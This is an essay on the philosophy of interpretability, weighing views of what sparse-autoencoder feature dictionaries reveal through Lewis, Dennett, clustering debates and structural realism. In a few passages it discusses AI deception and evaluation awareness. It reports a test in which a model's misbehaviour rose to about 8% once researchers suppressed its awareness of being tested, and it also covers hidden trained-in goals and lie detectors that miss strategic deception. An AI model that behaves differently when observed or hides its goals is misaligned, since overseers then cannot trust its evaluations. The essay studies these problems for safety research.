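In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis accepted that there are countless properties, including grue, but argued that only a small minority are perfectly natural. The best candidates come from physics, such as mass and charge. Things that share a perfectly natural property resemble each other, whereas two grue things may not. Other properties are more natural the more simply one can define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

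Lewis's measure breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue". A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can give a short definition of "grue", but the measure requires all definitions to start from the perfectly natural properties. The definition of "grue" is then longer than that of "green", because it has to include green, blue and a time.

Lewis argued for such properties on the grounds that they explain resemblance, help distinguish laws of nature from accidental regularities, and limit what words and thoughts can be about. Putnam had argued that almost any consistent theory is true under some interpretation of its words. Lewis replied that some interpretations are better than others because they assign more natural properties to the words. One could reply similarly to Sutter and colleagues, whose contrived mappings fit nearly any algorithm to nearly any network. Mappings could be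 ranked by how natural their variables are, instead of accepting every mapping that works.

It is unclear how anyone could know which properties are perfectly natural. Even a complete list from physics might not help with everyday concepts. A definition of "dog" in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long, and a definition of "dog if examined before t, and otherwise cat" in the same terms would be perhaps twice as long. When both definitions are that long, it is hard to see why a factor of two should separate a real kind from an artificial one.

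A follower of Lewis would rank dictionaries by how simply their entries can be defined in terms of the network's most basic quantities. Researchers would first need to settle whether those quantities are neurons, weights or something else.

### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete record, whether or not anyone has found that description. This test does not require a list of basic properties.

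Dennett illustrates this with pictures of black and white squares in a row, to which a computer has added different amounts of random noise. Each picture has 900 dots, so a complete record takes 900 bits. If the noise has flipped 1% of the dots, someone can describe the squares briefly and then list the nine exceptions, which takes about 70 bits. With 25% of the dots flipped, listing the exceptions takes about 725 bits, so using the pattern still saves some bits. At 50% it saves none, and the picture contains no pattern of squares even if the computer began by drawing them.

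A second example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but a person who tracks them can predict what will happen with far less work than a person who calculates every cell, though the prediction may be wrong when a glider runs into something. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real in the same sense, because attributing them to people lets us predict behaviour that we otherwise couldn't follow.

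More than one pattern can pass Dennett's test. One observer may choose a simple pattern and treat much of the data as noise, while another chooses a complicated pattern with fewer exceptions. If they bet on what comes next, they will lose on different occasions, but both may profit overall. Dennett sees no need for a further fact about which pattern is the true one. The data still constrain both patterns, since neither observer could profit if the data were pure noise.

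Dennett's test may count too many patterns as real. The parabola in Apollo Research's example passes because it makes the activations shorter to describe, even though the network does not use it. The length of a description also depends on the code, as the example of colours and shapes showed.

By this standard, a dictionary describes something real if it shortens the record of the data, even after corrections for its errors are included. Several dictionaries could meet this standard with different trade-offs between detail and noise. Researchers would also have to specify whether the data are the network's activations, its outputs or its responses to interventions.

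### Do clustering algorithms find kinds?

A recent debate about clustering is the closest precedent for the dispute over dictionaries. Clustering algorithms sort unlabelled data into groups, and as with dictionary learning, there are no correct labels to check the results against. Watson (2023), in *On the Philosophy of Unsupervised Learning*, presents clustering algorithms as tools for discovering natural kinds. Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, reconstructs the argument, including Watson's stronger claim that people identify natural kinds by clustering or by something very similar. Watson allows for more than one correct grouping of the same data, since clustering at different levels of detail gives different groups, each "the right answer to a different question".

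Tom Sterkenburg objected that the important choices are made before the algorithm starts. A clustering algorithm needs a measure of distance, and the measure can decide the result. Take four points at (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The k-means algorithm looks for a chosen number of groups, here two, with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups. Grouping the points into left and right gives a total of 4, and grouping them into top and bottom gives 9, so left and right is the better grouping. If a researcher records the vertical positions of the same points in units half as large, each 2 becomes a 4. The totals are then 16 and 9, so top and bottom is the better grouping.

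Sterkenburg's other objection was that clustering has no clear standard of success. Jon Kleinberg had proved in 2002 that no clustering method can satisfy three reasonable conditions at once:

- multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the groups
- every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances
- moving members of a group closer together, and separate groups further apart, does not change the groups

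For any two of the conditions, there is a method that satisfies both. For example, an algorithm that always returns a fixed number of groups can satisfy the conditions on distances, but it cannot produce every possible grouping.

Watson replied that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm, since little of an algorithm would remain without such choices. The argument requires only that some clustering methods find kinds. Watson also proposed that a successful grouping should be stable when researchers repeat the analysis on different samples of the data, and should generalise to new data.

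Mollema takes a position between them. Mollema argues that whether a grouping is a natural kind is an empirical question and not a property of an algorithm, so imperfect algorithms can still help scientists approximate kinds despite Kleinberg's theorem. But Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is so broad that almost any mental process could satisfy it. Everyday language is also a poor guide to kinds, as the use of "water" shows. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a commentary from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, separates the roles of algorithms and people more sharply. Algorithms construct clusters, and people must then establish by other means whether a cluster is a kind, for instance by checking whether patients in different clusters survive for different lengths of time.

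The dispute has practical consequences in medicine, where one research team used clustering to divide diabetes into five subtypes. Harrell (2024), in *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters*, suspects that these subtypes are only an inefficient way of sorting patients by prognosis, and would instead relate patients' characteristics directly to outcomes. Harrell also cites simulations with a known number of groups, in which clustering algorithms easily found the wrong number.

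Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that its title question has no answer until researchers say what the clusters are for. Some have realist aims and want to discover a structure that exists independently of their analysis. Others have constructive aims and want a convenient division of the data, whether or not it marks a real difference. For example, a company that divides its customers into five groups for a marketing campaign doesn't have to show that there are really five types of customer.

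Researchers who want to find real categories still have to make choices. The same objects usually fall into real categories in many ways, and a real category may not show up in a particular dataset. For example, men and women may answer an attitude survey so similarly that no algorithm could separate them. Researchers must therefore explain how the structure they are looking for would appear in the data, and choose a method accordingly. The k-means algorithm, for instance, penalises large distances within a group, so it is unsuitable for finding species, which can differ greatly in size and geographical range.

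Hennig does not think every classification is acceptable, because people experience a reality outside their control, and some distinctions seem impossible to avoid when they confront it. But Hennig thinks researchers should aim for agreement that a classification is legitimate and useful, not that it is the only one. Someone who followed this advice with a feature dictionary would state, before training it, what its entries were for and what evidence about the network would count against them.

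## Discovery, pluralism and usefulness as views of feature dictionaries

Interpretability researchers disagree about feature dictionaries much as philosophers disagree about natural kinds. Some think a trained network contains one list of features, which better methods will find (discovery). Others think several lists can be correct at once, because they answer different questions or describe different levels of detail (pluralism). A third group cares less about correctness and picks whatever tool does a given job best (usefulness). Structural realists think that individual entries are partly arbitrary, but that all good dictionaries preserve the same relations between activations and that these relations are real.

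The table sets out what someone who holds each view should expect from experiments.

| View | Larger dictionaries | Other seeds | Causal tests | Evidence against the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | New latents stop appearing once every feature has one | The same latents return | Each latent has one role, and no rival list passes | Endless splitting, or rival lists that pass every test |
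| Pluralism | Broad and narrow latents both support predictions | Runs may differ if each run's latents pass tests | Latents at several levels of detail pass | One list that is best for every question |
| Usefulness | The best size depends on the task | Differences matter only if performance changes | Only tests related to the task matter | One dictionary that wins on every task, including new ones |
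| Structural realism | Latents change, but relations between activations stay | The same | The shared relations affect behaviour | Good dictionaries with different geometries, or a shared geometry that the network ignores |

### A list inside the network

In 2024, Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, called the boldest version of the discovery view the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong linear representation hypothesis, that every variable the network computes with has its own direction, with a second claim, that each of these directions has a single meaning people can understand without studying the rest of the network. If both are true, a long enough list of directions and their meanings completely describes what the network does.

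Smith was unsure how many researchers would defend this outright, but thought many research plans depend on it. Anyone who hopes to prove a model safe by checking every feature needs the list of features to be complete and readable. When Elhage and colleagues defined features as properties that would get their own neuron in a large enough network, they assumed such properties exist before anyone trains the network. Williams and colleagues found similar assumptions in reviews of the field, in phrases such as "the true, disentangled features" and "carving neural networks at their joints".

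There is a reasonable case for the hypothesis. Researchers have found directions for many simple properties and have changed models' behaviour by manipulating those directions. Models can also recall facts for which nobody has found a latent. If a network can store a fact only by giving it a direction, the missing directions must exist, and a larger dictionary should find them. After training a dictionary of 34 million latents, Anthropic's researchers similarly speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features.

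So far, the measurements count against the discovery view. Reconstruction error kept falling as dictionaries grew, and many latents do not recur when training is repeated with another random seed. Defenders can blame sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because their training rewards splitting features even when the true features are known. But they then need some other reason to believe that a true list of features exists.

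### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists argue that successful theories are approximately true and that the things they posit exist, even those that nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Hilary Putnam wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". For example, satellite navigation relies on predictions from relativity, and their accuracy would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theory were far from true.

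Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this argument twice, first to the network itself, which resembles a theory because it compresses data and predicts new cases. They argue that its success would be miraculous if its internal structure did not roughly correspond to structure in the data, and so in the world. They infer that the network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its ur-explanation. This explanation consists of computations over learned representations.

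Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. They suppose that the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and that those activations are representations, which they define by three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For example, activations represent French if they carry information about whether a text is French, if the network uses that information, and if inserting it into the activations for a non-French text makes the network treat that text as French. They argue that it would be another miracle if an explanation met all these requirements and still differed greatly from the ur-explanation.

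This is a much higher standard than matching the network's outputs, which many different algorithms could do. But how strong the argument is depends on how often wrong explanations pass the tests. Suppose that one candidate explanation in 100 is right, and that 95% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones pass. Out of 10,000 candidates, 95 right ones and 495 wrong ones pass, so an explanation that passes has only a 16% chance of being right. Ignoring how few candidates are right to begin with is called the base-rate fallacy.

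Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's version of the argument, which avoids the fallacy by considering how often theories in a field succeed. If half of the 10,000 candidates passed, about half of all candidates would have to be right, and a passing explanation would have a 95% chance of being right. This calculation still assumes that wrong explanations rarely pass. That assumption does not hold for descriptions of latents, since the descriptions that Korznikov and colleagues tested were almost as accurate for a partly random dictionary as for a fully trained one.

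### Two successful dictionaries

The argument is weaker when several explanations succeed equally. For example, the dictionaries of six and nine latents for coloured shapes both reconstruct every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how faithful an explanation is by how closely its intermediate activations match the network's, so both dictionaries get a perfect score. A complete record of the network's arithmetic also gets a perfect score, although they consider it accurate but unilluminating.

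Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as brevity or ease of understanding, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that these criteria depend on the user. They point out that SAEs also rely on theory, since anyone who trains one assumes that features are sparse and linear. Anyone who chooses a TopK SAE also assumes that weakly active features seldom matter. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

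They nevertheless conclude that a network's ur-explanation is unique, which their argument does not establish. A success is no longer miraculous once an approximately true explanation accounts for it, and two explanations can both be approximately true. The tiny XOR network is a harder case, because two conflicting algorithms passed the same interchange test. Either the network really has both sets of variables, or an explanation can pass the test without being right.

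Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a faithful explanation is the 2023 account of how a neural network does modular addition. Later accounts kept the circles it described but revised its description of what the neurons do. Scientific realists often respond to such revisions by believing only in the parts of a theory that produced its successful predictions. For feature dictionaries, those parts would be whatever equally successful dictionaries have in common, which may be much less than a list of entries.

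### Labels and their use

Smith mainly criticises the second part of the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that every direction has one simple meaning. It is unclear what counts as simple, since nobody can say whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds. Adding more entries does not help. In Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*, a man with a perfect memory invents a number system in which each number has its own unrelated name, so the names don't show how the numbers are related. A dictionary with a separate latent for each coloured shape has a similar defect, because its entries are accurate but don't show that a blue square and a blue circle have the same colour.

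Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input. If a network had such a variable, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably find no pattern and might discard it as noise.

A direction's meaning may vary between parts of the network. Smith borrows Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Smith studied latents that small Pythia models use to track whether a noun is singular or plural. In the texts that activated them most strongly, many of these latents seemed to stand for something narrower, so a label based on those texts would misdescribe what the latents did in the grammatical task. To label an entry correctly, a researcher would have to know what later layers do with it, and so could not finish the list before studying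 the network's mechanisms.

### Knowledge without an entry

Smith also raises an objection to the first part of the hypothesis, taken from Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. Dennett attacked the assumption that a system can act on a piece of knowledge only if some part of the system represents it. If a chess player moves a knight by consulting an internal statement of the rule, something has to apply that statement. If applying each rule required another internal rule, the chain would never end. At some point the system must be built to behave correctly without consulting a rule, and Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

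Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It might prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave better results. The preference must be represented somewhere in the program, but the reasons for it may not be. Similarly, bacteria behave as though they were trying to leave many descendants, but nothing inside them represents that goal.

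This matters for safety because a network might pursue a goal or deceive people through the combined effect of many separate habits. A researcher could then find every explicit feature, see none labelled "deception", and wrongly conclude that the network does not deceive.

How often this happens is unknown. AlphaZero's search takes place outside its neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Some goals and plans do have explicit representations. Researchers have used SAEs to uncover a goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, and to find signs of planning. The objection therefore undermines the case for treating a complete list of features as a guarantee, but not the case for searching for particular dangerous features, a distinction Smith also draws.

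Smith later thought the essay had been too cautious and should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong, mainly because of another regress. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. A defender of discovery could avoid this by treating a feature as a variable whose meaning comes from its causes and effects, as the meaning of a thermometer reading does. The variables would still form a list, but the list alone would no longer explain the network's understanding. Smith thinks a hypothesis about directions alone, without the claim that people can interpret them, is easier to defend, but still has doubts about it.

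### Real features that people cannot read

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take seriously the possibility that a network's behaviour depends on concepts that no explanation could make understandable to people. They call such concepts alien. Explanatory Optimism is their conjecture that most of what matters in a network is not alien. They argue that interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true, but they offer no argument for the conjecture itself and ask others to make it precise and prove it. There is a little evidence for it. Researchers have extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to chess grandmasters, who then played better on related positions, so people can learn at least some concepts they lacked.

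The discovery view is harder to refute if it accepts features that people cannot interpret, because a defender can call any meaningless latent an alien concept. Causal tests limit this defence. An unlabelled latent that reappears across many training seeds, and whose removal has specific effects that removing a random direction does not, is a better candidate for a feature than an easily labelled latent without such effects. But an inventory full of uninterpretable features would be useless for the original safety plan, because nobody could tell which ones were dangerous.

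### Levels of mechanism

Pluralists doubt that a network has a single correct list of features. Williams and colleagues compare networks with living things, which biologists study at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems. Someone studying a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as one simple event, while someone studying the neuron explains it as the result of ion channels opening and closing. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and neither is more real. On this view, feature splitting troubles researchers only because they assume that one level of detail must be the true one.

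The comparison is inexact. Ion channels are parts of a neuron, and they explain how it fires. The three base64 latents in a larger dictionary are varieties of the broad base64 latent, as greyhounds are a variety of dog, rather than parts that explain how it works. So the case for accepting broad and narrow latents together has to rest on something closer to Dupré's view that many classifications are real. Each latent still has to support predictions of its own, as the latents for letters and digits do.

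Differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds need another explanation, because two dictionaries of the same size do not describe different levels. A pluralist can say that each run picks out some of the network's many real features, and the latent for Supreme Court citations may be one such feature. But this is plausible only for latents that pass tests on their own. Absorption is also hard to defend as a legitimate level of description, because nobody has a use for the concept "dog of any breed without its own entry".

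Pluralists therefore need a way to reject bad levels. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest treating the choice between neurons, latents, circuits and larger structures as a hypothesis, and testing it against evidence from neighbouring levels. In their example from neuroscience, while a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a region of its motor cortex are active in a way that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other.

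When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Apparently, either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A list of the neurons that predict the movement, however accurate, would not have shown this.

Hu and colleagues see a similar pattern in language models, where a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant while the components that implement it change with training or model size. They also cite subspaces that recur across SAE seeds even when individual latents do not. In such cases they would describe the model at the more stable level, so their pluralism is stricter than the view that any useful decomposition is acceptable.

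### From single cases to variables

Some researchers place features on a spectrum that runs from entries for single remembered cases, through entries for groups of cases the network treats alike, to the variables of the algorithm the network runs. Suppose a network names the coloured shape in a picture. One could describe the network by its answer to every picture, by nine groups of pictures, or by two variables, colour and shape. All three descriptions can be accurate for the same pictures.

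The middle description can be valuable even if the network really uses the two variables. Software testers often divide a program's inputs into groups that should produce similar behaviour and test a few from each group. A dictionary with nine latents would let a researcher do the same with a network. Some knowledge, such as celebrities' birthdays, may consist only of remembered cases.

The two descriptions make different predictions about combinations missing from the training pictures. If those pictures had included no blue squares, a network with separate variables for colour and shape might still name the first one it saw correctly, while a network that had stored the combinations would have nothing stored for it. A researcher can therefore withhold a combination from training and test which description predicts the network's behaviour. A pluralist could still use both lists, but only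 one would contain the variables that make the network generalise.

### Choosing by results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in 2025 why it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks. Researchers can measure these tasks on today's models, and choose them because success would suggest they are closer to a larger goal, such as detecting a model that hides its intentions.

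The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but found it hard to tell how much any improvement mattered. It learned more from proxy tasks. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built from a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. SAEs also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. They were more helpful when researchers did not know in advance what to look for, and revealed, for instance, that a model represents whether it knows facts about a given person or thing. The team concluded that SAEs were useful but did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

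*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the approach with a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from SAEs worked no better than a direction found by a simpler method. Someone who judges tools by results may therefore choose not to use a dictionary.

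This attitude resembles Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory needs only to get observable facts right. A researcher can likewise use an SAE's latents to predict and control a model without believing that the model contains them. This view fits the evidence that the best dictionary changes with the task, but it does not explain why a dictionary works when it does, which realists want to know.

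### How much a task requires

Judging feature dictionaries by their results can also set too low a standard. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues warn that pragmatism without discipline can turn into "an excuse for vagueness", because researchers can claim success on easy tasks and avoid asking whether it will generalise. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

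The DeepMind team recognises the danger. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about their intention to lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, and to change the proxy when they do. But to foresee where they will diverge, a researcher needs some idea of why the detector works, so judging a method by its usefulness still depends partly on claims about what is inside the network.

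*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different complaint, that researchers who try to improve both understanding and performance will end up pursuing performance because it is easier to measure. They would then keep methods that beat simple baselines, whether or not those methods helped anyone understand the network better. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it.

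Joshi and colleagues suggest a more exact way to connect dictionaries with purposes: asking how much of a dictionary has to be unique for a given task. Suppose one method returns two quantities, a and b, and another returns a + b and a − b. A linear classifier can use either pair equally well, because it can recover a as half the sum of the second pair. For steering, it may be enough to know the plane that contains both quantities. But someone who wants to edit a single fact stored in a needs a itself, since changing a + b would also affect b.

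According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), each of three claims about a latent needs its own test: that it predicts a text's sentiment, that it can steer that sentiment, and that it takes part in the model's own judgement of the sentiment. A user who only wants to sort reviews by sentiment needs to test only the first.

### The geometry that dictionaries share

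Structural realism began as a response to the history of science. Successful theories have often turned out to be wrong about what exists, which is a problem for the no-miracles argument. In 1989 John Worrall pointed out that their mathematics often survives. Augustin Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in an elastic ether when he derived his equations for how much light a surface reflects. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept the equations. Structural realists conclude that we learn from science about relations, not about the nature of the things related.

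On this view, a dictionary's latents are like coordinates. For example, one dictionary might have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), with both allowing negative strengths. The activations (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the codes (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the first dictionary, and (1.6, −1.2) and (1.4, 0.2) in the second. The strengths all differ, but both dictionaries give the same code lengths and a dot product of 2 between the two codes. Joshi and colleagues interpret uniqueness proofs this way, as results about which structure one can recover and not about which entities exist.

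In the coloured shapes example, the activations for a blue square and a blue circle have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while those for a blue square and a red circle have a similarity of 0. These similarities arrange the nine combinations in a grid of three colours by three shapes, and they are the same whether the dictionary has six entries or nine. A structural realist would report the grid and treat the number of entries as a matter of convenience.

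In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends a related view of word meaning. Two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if their activation spaces have different dimensions. The discovery of SAE latents seems to challenge this view, because it suggests that a model might represent "king" by combining features such as "male" and "royal" rather than by relating it to other words. Grindrod argues that the relational view survives, provided that the features are countable.

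Structural realism has some experimental support. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how separately trained models often have similar representations, even though the numbers in them are incompatible. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports a test on artificial sequences for which theory specifies what each history implies about the future (its "belief state") and how similar any two belief states are. Transformers and LSTMs, an older and quite different type of network, both reproduced the correct similarities. But nobody knows the correct similarities for large language models. Image and text models also agreed much less about each item's ten nearest neighbours in large collections than in small ones.

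Few people in machine learning seem to have adopted the view explicitly. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) classified five papers and found that none took a structural realist position. Three treated structure as something people impose. Culcu did the classification alone, and none of the five papers was about SAEs, so the result is weak evidence about what interpretability researchers think.

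A more serious difficulty is that the shared geometry may be trivial. Two dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly must agree on the relations between activations, but a researcher could measure those relations without training any dictionary. To say something new, a structural realist has to pick out particular relations as important, such as those that form a grid or a circle.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's structural realism in 1928. If we can choose the relations freely, any collection with enough members has any structure we like. The unrestricted mappings of Sutter and colleagues, which fit almost any algorithm to a network, depend on the same freedom. Fixing the relations in advance, for example as cosine similarities, removes that freedom. But a network's outputs do not determine those similarities, as the linear autoencoder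 showed.

The geometry of a network's representations also doesn't determine how the network uses them. As with the meta-SAE, the same grid of coloured shapes could come from a network with six features or one with nine. Similarly, the weekdays form a circle, but Gupta and colleagues found that they behave like separate states in an early layer. A structural realist who described the circle as a continuous scale of time would therefore be wrong about the computation, despite describing the geometry correctly.
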